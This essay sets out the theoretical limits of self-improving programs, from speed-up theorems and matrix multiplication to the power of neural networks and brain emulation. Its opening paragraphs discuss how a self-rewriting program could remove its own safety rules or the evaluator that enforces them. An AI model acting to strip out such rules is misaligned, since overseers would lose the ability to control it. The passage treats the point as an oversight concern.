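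The risk also grows over a long line of successors. If each accepted rewrite has a 1% chance of doing hidden damage, there is only a 37% chance that 100 rewrites in a row do no damage. Keeping the total risk below 1% over a billion rewrites would require a risk of about one in 100 billion for each, far lower than ordinary testing can establish. This was a major reason for seeking proofs.

The evaluator also needs protection. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a program can rewrite all of its own code, no safety rule in that code is permanent, because some sequence of rewrites removes the rule or the evaluator that enforces it. A permanent rule must be enforced by hardware or people that the program cannot alter.

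A parent can combine proof and testing, for example by proving that a new subroutine gives the same answers as the old one, then timing both to see which is faster. For most changes that matter, such as a new way of learning from an environment that nobody can fully describe, no proof is available. A parent that requires proof will reject all of these changes, including the good ones. Testing allows it to accept them, but it will sometimes choose a worse successor.

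## Successors that do the same work faster

No successor can compute a function that a universal parent cannot, but it may compute the same functions much faster. The parent can gain some of that speed by running the successor's description. In 1966 Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns showed that a universal machine with two tapes can simulate *t* steps of another machine in about *t* log *t* steps, times a constant that depends on the machine being simulated. If the successor is faster because it uses a better method, and that method saves much more time than simulation adds, the parent gains from running it too. The parent then lacks only the description, so whether it can get faster depends on whether faster programs exist and whether a machine can find them.

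### Linear speed-up

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Stearns proved that a Turing machine with several tapes has a successor that is faster by any constant factor, apart from the time needed to read the input. The successor packs each block of *m* squares on the parent's tape into one square, with a separate symbol for every possible content of the block. In *m* steps the parent's head cannot get past the blocks next to its own, so the successor can do the same work in six:

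1. It visits the two neighbouring blocks and returns, which takes four steps.
2. It looks up the result of the parent's next *m* steps in its table, and writes that result in at most two more steps.

This gain requires a much larger table of rules. If the parent uses 0, 1 and blank, a successor that is twice as fast needs blocks of 12 squares and 3^12 = 531,441 symbols. One that is ten times as fast needs blocks of 60 squares and about 4 × 10^28 symbols, with rules for all of them. The theorem counts every step equally, however large the table is, so the successor is faster only because it is a bigger machine. A parent can easily apply this method to its own description, but no physical machine could hold the larger tables. Processors that handle 64 bits at a time instead of 8 get a modest speedup in the same way.

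### Functions with no fastest program

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some functions have no fastest program, even when constant factors are ignored. His speed-up theorem holds for any computable rate of improvement. For an exponential rate, there is a function f such that, for every program that computes f, another program takes at most log *t* steps where the first takes *t*, on all but finitely many inputs. A third program is faster than the second by the same rate, and so on without end. The list of exceptions can grow each time, so the running time on any particular input does not fall indefinitely.

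A standard proof builds f to be slow for every program. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let h be a function that grows extremely fast. To set f(*n*), find the lowest-numbered program *i*, up to *n*, that is still on the list and answers on input *n* in fewer than h(*n* − *i*) steps. Make f(*n*) differ from its answer and cross it off. If there is no such program, let f(*n*) be 0. Then:

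- Any program *i* that computes f takes at least h(*n* − *i*) steps on all but finitely many inputs, because otherwise the construction would have crossed it off.
- For any *k*, a program can compute f without running the first *k* programs if it contains a table of which ones the construction crosses off, and when. It then takes little more than h(*n* − *k*) steps.

If *k* is much larger than *i*, the program with the table is far faster than program *i*. The table is finite, so it exists, but no general procedure can produce it, because such a procedure would have to determine whether each program will ever answer fast enough for the construction to cross it off.

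Blum returned to this problem in *On Effective Procedures for Speeding Up Algorithms* (1971). He proved that, for any function, no procedure can turn every program for it into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs. For a large class of functions, however, a procedure can turn every program into one that is faster on infinitely many inputs.

The same limit applies to a line of successors. Suppose a machine could print an endless list of correct programs for f, each much faster than the last. A single program D could run them all side by side, giving half its time to the first, a quarter to the second and so on, and return the first answer. D would take only about 2^*k* times as long as the *k*-th program, a constant factor for each *k*. But D also computes f, so by Blum's theorem some other program for f is exponentially faster than D. That program is also faster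 than every program on the list, so the machine will never print it.

Blum designed these functions to have this property, and his theorem does not imply that practical problems behave the same way.

### Universal search and Hutter's algorithm

For some problems there is a program that no successor can beat by more than a constant factor. Leonid Levin described one in 1973 for problems where a proposed answer is easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. His *universal search* works in phases. In phase *i*, it runs every self-delimiting program of up to *i* bits, giving a program of *l* bits 2^(*i* − *l*) steps, and checks whatever the programs print. All the runs in phase *i* together take at most 2^*i* steps. If some program of *l* bits finds and checks the answer in *t* steps, the search therefore succeeds within

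4 × 2^*l* × *t* steps,

apart from the work of switching between programs. The factor 2^*l* stays the same however large the problem is, but it is enormous. For a program of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, it is roughly 10^30. If that program needs a microsecond, the bound on the search is more than 10^17 years. Levin's result is compatible with Blum's because there is no quick way to check a proposed value of Blum's functions.

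Marcus Hutter replaced the quick check with a proof in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). His algorithm starts with any program for the function, however slow, and divides its time between three tasks:

- It spends a tenth going through proofs in a formal theory. It records each program that provably computes the same function within a provable time limit.
- It spends another tenth working out these limits for the current input, to find the recorded program with the lowest one.
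- It spends the rest running that program.

Let *q* be any program with such a proof, and *t*(*x*) its time limit on input *x*. Hutter's algorithm takes at most

5*t*(*x*) + *d* × (the time needed to compute *t*(*x*)) + *c* steps,

where *d* and *c* depend on *q* but not on *x*. On large enough inputs it is therefore at most about five times slower than *q*, as long as the time limit is easy to compute. But *c* includes the time needed to find the proof, which, as Schmidhuber points out, grows exponentially with the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 characters at eight bits each, 2^8,000 is about 10^2,408.

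One of Blum's functions would still have a program much faster than Hutter's algorithm. That program must lack either a proof that it is correct or a provable time limit that is easy to compute, since otherwise Hutter's algorithm would nearly match it.

In practice, a program that is "optimal up to a constant" leaves nearly all the useful improvements to be made. Matrix multiplication takes up much of the computing time in training and running neural networks. AI systems have recently made it faster by a constant factor on real hardware, and have also reduced the rate at which the work grows with the size of the matrices.

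### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves programs. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automated evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a *kernel*, a low-level routine that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. Large matrices do not fit in a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tile sizes that made the kernel 23% faster on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

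The two figures imply that the kernel accounted for about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that. Still, AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so an AI system shortened the training of its own successors. The kernel was also easier to evaluate than a model's general ability, because the evaluator could time it and check its output.

### Faster ways to multiply matrices

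The textbook method for multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices computes each of the *n*² entries of the result with *n* multiplications, or *n*³ in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen cut each matrix into four blocks and found a way to combine them that takes seven block multiplications instead of eight. Applying the same method to the blocks, then to the blocks within them, reduces the number of operations to about *n*^2.81, since log₂ 7 is about 2.81.

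Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* describes a line of research, which grew out of Strassen's discovery, that looks for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications. Strassen's method needs 49 for two 4 by 4 matrices, and AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, the new method lowers the exponent in the running time from 2.807 to 2.792. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of the 54 sizes it tried and improved on it for 14.

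The other line of research looks for ω, the lowest possible exponent as *n* grows. By 2026, decades of work had lowered the upper bound to 2.371177. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to help design a better optimisation algorithm for this search. Then, on 2 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers.

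OpenAI's proof did not construct the faster algorithms. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed them explicitly, starting from a way to save polynomial multiplications. Suppose that a program needs to multiply a polynomial A by each of the polynomials P₁ to P₍c+1₎, all in the variable *z*. It can multiply A by the *c* differences P₁ − *z*P₂, P₂ − *z*P₃ and so on, then add the results after multiplying them by 1, *z*, *z*² and so on. Nearly everything cancels:

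A(P₁ − *z*P₂) + *z*A(P₂ − *z*P₃) + … = AP₁ − *z*^*c* AP₍c+1₎.

If *c* is large enough, the two remaining terms do not overlap. The program can read off AP₁ and work out the other products one at a time, so *c* multiplications give *c* + 1 products. The differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials, which cancels the saving, but the gap between the two terms has room for part of one more product. That makes *c* + 2 products from *c* multiplications. Pass increases this gain by using many variables, then turns it into a method for matrices like Strassen's. For each *c*, the method can reach any exponent above

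(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*).

| *c* | Exponents above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

Even *c* = 10 beats the record from before OpenAI's work. Unlike the faster programs in Blum's theorem, these come from a single procedure, so a machine could generate an endless series of them by raising *c*. Their exponents approach 2.25 but never go below it.

### The lower bound

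*Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, a paper from October, showed that OpenAI's ingredients could not give an exponent below 9/4, but left open whether another method could. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI settled the question on 24 November with a second AI-generated proof, which shows that ω is exactly 9/4 whichever number system (or *field*) the entries come from. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2, the lowest conceivable value, since the result has *n*² entries. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that a constant multiple of *n*² multiplications is necessary.

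The proof assumes that some algorithm has an exponent below 9/4 and derives a contradiction. Such an algorithm could be used to repeatedly compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than a separately proved minimum size. The proof checker Lean has verified the value of the exponent, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that an independent rebuild of the Lean proof passed two separate checkers.

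For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, and with constant factors ignored, the exponents give these counts:

| Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|
| 3 (textbook method) | 10^12 |
| 2.81 (Strassen) | 1.7 × 10^11 |
| 2.37 (best before OpenAI's work) | 3 × 10^9 |
| 2.25 (the lowest possible) | 10^9 |
| 2 (impossible) | 10^8 |

For *n* = 10,000, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.25 reduces the count a thousandfold. If ω were 2, the count would fall by another factor of ten, but the lower bound rules this out for every successor, however capable. The theorem also shows that, at every size, any exact method built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. That is 500 million for *n* = 10,000. For *n* = 4 it is only 12, far below the 48 that AlphaEvolve's method uses, so the theorem does not rule out better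 methods at small sizes.

The ceiling applies only to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. A successor could still save time by accepting approximate results, skipping zero entries, or using a network that needs fewer multiplications.

### Why a better exponent may not help real hardware

The exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become larger, but a method with a lower exponent can have a much larger constant factor. Suppose the textbook method takes *n*³ steps and a new one takes 10^12 × *n*^2.25. The new method is faster only when *n*^0.75 is above 10^12, that is, when *n* is above 10^16. A matrix of that size would have 10^32 entries. These constants are made up, but Pass calls his own algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, notes that the original proof gives "no competitive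 finite matrix size".

Counting arithmetic operations also leaves out the time a chip spends moving numbers between memory and its processors, and how much of the work it can do in parallel. A method with fewer multiplications can be slower if it needs more additions or moves more data. AlphaEvolve's kernel improvement came from better tile sizes, which use a chip's memory more efficiently without changing the exponent.

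## Neural networks, brains and what a computation can copy

The artificial neural networks that rely on this matrix multiplication consist of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called a *weight*. A unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A person with pencil and paper could carry out each of these steps, so a Turing machine can too, although it does not look much like a neural network. The weights and the procedure for using them form a description in Turing's sense.

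The theorems about Turing machines therefore apply to a network that produces another network. The first network has no general way to test whether its successor will ever produce an answer, and without input it can add very little algorithmic information. Only an idealised network with infinitely precise weights, or a brain, could be an exception.

### Networks of all-or-none neurons

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated a neuron as a device that either fires or stays silent at each time step. Depending on the connections, neuron 3 might fire at time *t* under any of these conditions:

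- neuron 1 or neuron 2 fired at *t* − 1
- neuron 1 and neuron 2 both fired at *t* − 1
- neuron 1 fired at *t* − 1 and neuron 2 did not

Combinations of such neurons can compute any logical function of their inputs. Loops add memory. For example, a neuron that excites itself keeps firing after a single input, so it stores one bit.

McCulloch and Pitts remarked in the paper that a network with a tape, and the means to scan and change it, can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. A network with loops but no tape can compute only some of them. Biophysicists had already been working on mathematical theories of neural networks. According to Piccinini (2004), the new step was to use Turing's concept of computation to explain how neural mechanisms might work.

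Without a tape, a network of ten such neurons has only 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. A machine with a fixed number of states and no tape is a *finite automaton*, and the sets of strings it can recognise are the *regular languages*. It can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but not whether a string of any length contains as many 0s as 1s. For example, if the ten-neuron network is given strings of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 1,024 zeros, two of these 1,025 strings must leave it in the same state. It will then give the same answer for both when the same number of 1s follows, although only one of them can have as many 0s as 1s.

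The same argument applies to any network that stores each value with a fixed number of digits, and to a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, which has about 2^(1.4 × 10^11) states. Being a finite automaton is therefore not a serious limitation in practice.

### Using a number as a tape

A network doesn't need a separate tape if its units hold numbers of unlimited precision. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) studied units that hold fractions between 0 and 1. At each step, a unit computes a weighted sum of the units' previous values and applies a function σ, which changes negative sums to 0 and sums above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged.

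Two of the fractions store a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of the scanning head. The machine only changes the end nearest the head, so each fraction *q* works like a stack of symbols. In base 4, the digit 1 stands for a 0 on the tape and the digit 3 stands for a 1. The stack 1, 0, 1, with the nearest symbol first, becomes

*q* = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

The network then handles the stack with simple arithmetic:

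| Operation | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top symbol | σ(4*q* − 2) | 55/64 gives 1 |
| Remove the top symbol *b* | 4*q* − 2*b* − 1 | 55/64 becomes 7/16 |
| Add a symbol *b* | *q*/4 + *b*/2 + 1/4 | 7/16 becomes 55/64 when *b* is 1 |

The encoding leaves gaps between the possible values. *q* is at least 3/4 if the top symbol is 1 and below 1/2 if the top symbol is 0. One calculation therefore gives exactly 1 or 0.

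Siegelmann and Sontag proved that such networks can simulate every Turing machine in a number of steps proportional to the number the machine itself takes. They estimated that 1,058 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine. The halting problem therefore applies to these networks too, so no procedure can determine for every such network whether a given unit will ever reach the value 0.

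Each symbol on the tape takes up two bits of the fraction. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 bits of precision, so it can hold only 26 symbols. With any fixed precision, the network is again a finite automaton unless it can also write to an external memory.

### What transformers gain from intermediate steps

Large language models use a kind of network called a *transformer*. It splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an *attention* mechanism combines information from different positions in the text. The model then outputs one new token.

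A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is, so if it answers immediately, it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that such transformers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size with "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates.

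A *chain of thought* gets around the fixed depth. The transformer writes intermediate tokens, and each becomes part of the input for the next. If the numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length *n*, the known results for suitable attention mechanisms are:

| Intermediate steps | Problems that transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log *n* | Only problems in TC⁰ |
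| About *n* | All those solvable in linear time, and none that need much more than *n*² steps |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can solve |

In the proofs, the tokens the transformer writes serve as a record of a Turing machine's run. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up all earlier head movements to get the head's position, looks up the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

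*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested transformers on combining a series of rearrangements of five objects, where each result depends on the one before. In most cases, transformers that answered directly were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five answers. Those that wrote out the partial results could learn the task.

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, although most researchers expect it to be. But Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that longer chains add power once a chain is at least as long as the input. For any ε above zero, transformers with about *r*^(1+ε) steps can solve some problems that transformers with about *r* steps cannot, so going from *n* to *n*^1.01 steps adds power, where *n* is the input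 length.

The usual proof of such a theorem for Turing machines needs a universal machine, and it is unclear what a "universal transformer" would be. Le and colleagues instead used simulations between transformers and Turing machines. Because these simulations lose some speed, they prove only that a transformer can do more with about *t*^9 steps than with *t*. To narrow this gap, the proof adds meaningless symbols to the input, which gives the transformer more steps because its step budget depends on the input's length. If *n*^1.01 steps were no better than *n*, this padding would show that the next small increase doesn't help either, and so on, until the total increase was large enough to contradict the first result.

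These results allow more precision for longer inputs, which a trained model doesn't have. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought. Its codes for positions in the text eventually repeat, and very small attention weights round to zero. Unlimited precision does not completely solve the problem. For a transformer with L layers, changing one token in an input of length *n*, other than the last, changes the final output by at most a constant times

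(ln *n*)^(L−1) / *n*.

The effect of changing one input digit on the transformer's output shrinks towards zero as the input length *n* grows, but changing one digit of a sum can change the whole answer. For long enough inputs, the transformer therefore cannot always give the right answer by a clear margin.

Qiao and colleagues also proved that fixed-precision transformers can match any Turing machine if they are given an external memory and simple tools. This agrees with McCulloch and Pitts's conclusion that a finite network needs a tape. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction in which the precision required inside the network grows only as log log *t* for a computation of *t* steps. For a trillion steps, log log *t* is about five.

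All these theorems concern what a transformer could do with some choice of weights. Training may never find those weights, as *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) warns. The upper limits still apply to trained transformers, because training cannot give a transformer an ability that no choice of weights provides.

### Real-valued weights and noise

Rational weights keep a network within the Turing limit, but real weights seem to take it beyond that limit. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1993) proved that networks with real weights can recognise every language, including uncomputable ones, in exponential time. In polynomial time, they can solve the problems in P/poly, a class in which a machine receives a hint that depends only on the length of its input. This class contains some uncomputable problems because the hints may be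 uncomputable. A single irrational weight is enough for both results.

In a simple example, a network solves the halting problem only because one of its weights already contains all the answers. All programs are numbered, and the weight is 0.*d*₁*d*₂*d*₃…, where *dᵢ* is 1 if program *i* halts and 0 if it does not. To determine whether program *i* halts, the network repeatedly multiplies the weight by ten and removes the leading digit until it reaches *dᵢ*.

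The logician Martin Davis objected to calling this an advance on Turing. In *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002), he explained that the network computes an ordinary computable function of its weights. The weights are in effect inputs, so he was not surprised that arbitrary inputs could produce arbitrary outputs.

Siegelmann and Sontag had a physical reason for using real weights. The behaviour of an electrical circuit or a spring depends on constants, such as resistance or stiffness, that nobody can measure exactly and that might not be computable numbers. *Super-Turing Computation* describes a network with rational weights and a coin that comes up 1 with some real-valued probability *p*. This network can also compute more than a Turing machine can, even though it has no direct access to *p*.

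Getting answers from the coin would be very slow, however. Estimating *p* to *k* binary digits takes roughly 4^*k* tosses, so 20 digits take about a trillion.

Noise is a more serious difficulty. The fortieth decimal digit of a weight changes its value by at most about 10^−39, and any physical disturbance larger than that can hide it. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, asked what an analogue network can compute if noise disturbs its state at every step and its answers only have to be correct with a fixed probability above one half, such as 60%. They proved that it can recognise only regular languages, even with arbitrary real weights and unlimited time. The argument runs roughly as follows:

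1. After reading an input, a noisy network has a probability distribution over its possible states instead of one definite state.
2. Noise blurs these distributions, so a finite collection is enough to approximate all of them to any required accuracy.
3. Further steps cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. If two inputs lead to nearly the same distribution, the network must give the same answer after both, whatever input follows.
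4. The network therefore has only finitely many states that matter, so a finite automaton can replace it.

The theorem holds for noise of any strength, as long as the noise spreads the state smoothly over a range of values. It covers networks of spiking neurons as well as artificial ones. *On probabilistic analog automata* (Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann, 2003) extended the theorem to a wider class of machines.

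For every regular language, some network can still recognise it perfectly if the noise always stays below a certain limit. Gaussian noise has no such limit, since it occasionally produces a very large disturbance. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that with Gaussian noise, a network with loops cannot even recognise the strings that begin with 0, because it eventually loses the first symbol. In effect, each step has at least some fixed chance of erasing everything the network has stored about earlier symbols. If that chance is 1%, the probability that the first symbol still has any influence after 1,000 steps is at most about 0.004%.

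The same reasoning applies to a digital computer, where a disturbance can flip a bit. Computers keep *c* extremely small by restoring each bit to 0 or 1, so they can store data far longer than anyone needs it. An analogue machine can use the same method, but then it loses the unlimited digits that seemed to make it more powerful than a Turing machine.

### Three grades of copying

Whether a machine can copy a brain depends on how much of the brain it has to copy.

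| Grade | What has to agree | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching behaviour | Answers on the tests that someone has run | Running the tests |
| Computing the same function | Answers to every possible input | A proof, or a check of every input |
| Reproducing the mechanism | Internal states and the way they change | Measuring and disturbing the inside of both systems |

Sorting programs show how the grades differ. Two programs may agree on a thousand test lists, yet one may fail on lists with repeated entries. If they agree on every list, they compute the same function, but one reproduces the other's mechanism only if it also goes through the same steps. One may swap neighbouring entries, for example, while the other splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results.

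Training a network on examples is meant to match behaviour. A language model trained on human writing gives the same answers as people to many questions, but nothing guarantees that it will do so on inputs unlike those in its training or tests. In Lu's example of hidden rules, two rules gave the same results for three test numbers but different results for a fourth.

*Brain emulation* aims to reproduce a brain's mechanism. Researchers try to map its cells and connections, then simulate how each cell responds to its inputs. They have to decide how much detail to keep. A simulation might represent each neuron as a single unit, or include its branches, individual ion channels or chemical reactions. If it leaves out something that matters, its behaviour will eventually differ from the brain's.

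A successor can outperform a brain without reproducing the brain's mechanism. A chess program can beat every human player by a method no human uses. Emulating a brain matters to the theory because it might copy every human ability at once, including those that nobody knows how to test.

### The argument from physics

The general argument that a machine can copy a brain does not depend on any particular map or simulation:

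1. A Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any required accuracy.
2. A brain is a physical system, and its behaviour results entirely from physical processes.
3. Therefore a Turing machine can simulate a brain to any required accuracy.
4. Some finite accuracy is enough to preserve the brain's abilities.
5. Therefore a Turing machine can have those abilities.

Premise 1 is the *physical Church–Turing thesis*. It is much stronger than the original thesis about pencil-and-paper methods, and could be false even if the original is true. The argument allows the simulation to run far more slowly than a brain, and it does not address whether a simulated brain would be conscious.

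One objection to premises 1 and 4 is that brains use analogue quantities, such as voltages and chemical concentrations, which seem to have infinitely many digits. But ion channels open and close partly at random, and synapses often fail to pass on a signal. The theorem of Maass and Orponen suggests that, with such noise, the later digits cannot reliably contribute to anything a brain does.

Another possible objection to premise 4 is *chaos*, the rapid growth of small differences in some physical systems. A simulation could still reproduce a person's abilities even though chaos prevents it from forecasting their exact thoughts. If an error doubles at every step, an error of one part in 10^15 reaches full size after about 50 steps. Each further step of accurate prediction requires one more binary digit of the starting state, and nobody could measure a living brain precisely enough to predict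 it for long. But a simulation doesn't have to follow the same path as the brain to have the same abilities. Random molecular motion constantly pushes a real brain off its path, and the person can still add and speak.

Some physical theories may have uncomputable solutions. Savelyev (2020), in *Incompleteness for Stably Consistent Formal Systems*, expects this of fluid flow and of several bodies moving under gravity, as classical mechanics describes them, although a more accurate theory might make both computable. Many such results concern what happens over unlimited time, like the question of whether a unit in a network will ever reach 0. Predicting the next minute to a stated accuracy is much easier. Nobody has built a machine that surpasses Turing's, and *Practical Intractability* (2012) treats the dispute over such machines as a question of whether anyone could physically build one.

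Quantum effects make simulation slower but not impossible. A complete description of *n* two-state particles needs 2^*n* numbers, about 10^15 for 50 particles and 10^90 for 300. A Turing machine has unlimited time and tape, so it can still calculate the probability of each outcome. Quantum theory allows random outcomes, which no deterministic machine can predict. Case notes that if a discrete universe is random but its probabilities are computable, its expected behaviour is computable too. A machine with a source of random bits could then produce behaviour with the right probabilities.

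The physicist Roger Penrose agrees that known quantum theory is computable, but he proposes that a future theory will include an uncomputable process. He has worked with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff on how brain cells might use it. Their proposal requires quantum states to survive inside the cells. In 2000 Max Tegmark estimated that such states would last between 10^−20 and 10^−13 seconds, while nerve signals take about 10^−3 seconds. Hameroff and two colleagues recalculated the lifetime as 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds, which is still shorter than a nerve signal. Even if the states lasted longer, that would not show that the brain does anything uncomputable.

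Someone who believes in a non-physical mind can reject premise 2, and the computability of physics would then settle little about human ability. Davis argues in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* that brains certainly carry out algorithms. Nobody knows whether they do anything else, but he thinks the simplest hypothesis is that they do not.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas and later Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that the conclusion must be false, whichever premise is to blame. *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives the basic argument:

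1. Consider all the mathematical statements that some mathematician accepts.
2. If her mind is equivalent to a Turing machine, a machine can list these statements, and their consequences form a formal theory.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a statement G that this theory does not prove if it is consistent.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's proof and see that G is true.
5. G is then among the statements she accepts, so the theory does prove it after all. This is a contradiction, so her mind is not equivalent to a Turing machine.

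Step 4 fails unless she knows that everything she accepts is consistent. Gödel's proof shows only that if the theory is consistent, G is true. A machine can prove that conditional statement too. She would also need to know exactly which statements she accepts, or which machine she is equivalent to. She could be a machine without knowing this.

A second problem arises even without machines. Let G be a statement equivalent to "the mathematician does not know G". If she knew G, it would be true, and then she would not know it. So she does not know G, which means that G is true. But she can follow this proof herself, so she seems to know G. This *Knower paradox* shows that the assumption in step 4, that following a proof always gives knowledge of its conclusion, can lead to a contradiction by itself.

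Case adds that nobody claims to have found anyone who can list all the truths of arithmetic or solve the halting problem. The argument relies on what the mathematician could supposedly do in principle, not on anything she has done.

Gödel concluded, more carefully, that if an idealised mathematician is consistent, then either the mind is not a machine or there are problems about whole numbers that it can never solve. He hoped for the first alternative, which he put in a 1951 lecture as "the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine" (quoted in Sieg, 2020, *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*). He later looked for a method of finding ever stronger axioms that people could follow but machines could not. He also accused Turing of trying to prove in 1936 that mental procedures never go beyond mechanical ones, but Sieg points out that Turing had not tried to prove this.

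Mathematicians make mistakes and correct them, so the assumption of consistency is doubtful. Savelyev replaces it with a weaker one. He models humanity as a process that can assert a statement and later withdraw it. A statement is *stable* if the process asserts it at some point and never withdraws it afterwards. Savelyev assumes only that the stable statements are consistent.

A machine that is allowed to revise its answers can start by labelling every program as never halting, run all the programs side by side, and change a program's label if it halts. The final labels solve the halting problem. An ordinary machine can do this only because nobody can tell when it has made its last correction. An idealised mathematician who has finished making corrections might therefore be uncomputable even if every real mathematician is a machine.

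Savelyev proved that Gödel's theorem still applies to such processes under a slightly stronger consistency assumption. Either human brains contain uncomputable processes, or there is a true statement of arithmetic that humanity will never settle. Lucas and Penrose would need an independent reason to reject the second possibility. Savelyev also doubts Penrose's method because its steps are computable, yet they are supposed to prove that the method itself is not.

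### Simulated neurons, worms and flies

Experiments can show how well simulations match parts of a brain, though they cannot prove that a brain is computable. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to imitate one neuron from the outer layer of a rat's brain. The networks received the same inputs as the neuron and had to predict its output to the nearest millisecond. They needed five to eight layers to do this accurately.

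Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules that make a neuron's response to several inputs very different from the sum of its responses to each. When the researchers removed these receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. A neuron is therefore far more complicated than a unit in an artificial network, but a network of those units can still imitate it.

The figure of five to eight layers depends on the type of network used to imitate the neuron, so it is not a general measure of the neuron's complexity. In 2023 another group designed a unit with slowly fading internal memories that matched the same data with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of millions. Both groups were imitating a detailed computer model of a neuron, not recordings from a living one. Their work shows that one computation can replace another, but how much the detailed model missed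 is still unknown.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. BAAIWorm, a model from December 2024, simulates 136 of the neurons in detail, along with the worm's body and surroundings. The simulated worm moves towards food in a realistic zigzag.

Wiring alone does not determine how signals travel. In 2023 researchers at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they do not touch. A simulation must include these chemical signals as well as the strength and effect of each connection.

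In October 2024, the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 of these neurons. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical properties and took from the map only the connections and whether each one excites or inhibits. When they activated the cells that detect sugar, the simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding.

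Janne Lappalainen and colleagues simulated 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. They took the connections from a map of the fly's wiring and trained the unknown values until the network could detect motion. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although they had not trained it on recordings of neural activity.

In 2025 researchers released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulated fly body controlled by a brain model like Shiu's. The body walked, groomed itself and fed, but the developers chose how the activity of a few output neurons would trigger ready-made movements. The fly's lifelike behaviour is therefore weaker evidence about the brain model than it seems.

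These projects aim to reproduce a mechanism, but researchers have so far confirmed only parts of it and a small range of behaviour. None of the projects has found a step that a computer could not simulate. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly's. The largest detailed map of mammalian brain tissue published by 2025 covered one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections.

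### What turns on the answer

If some human abilities depend on an uncomputable process, no ordinary program can fully match them, no matter how many generations of programs led to it. Engineers might still build a different kind of machine that uses the same process. The limit on programs would matter only if the range of questions were unlimited, since a program can store the answers to any finite list of them.

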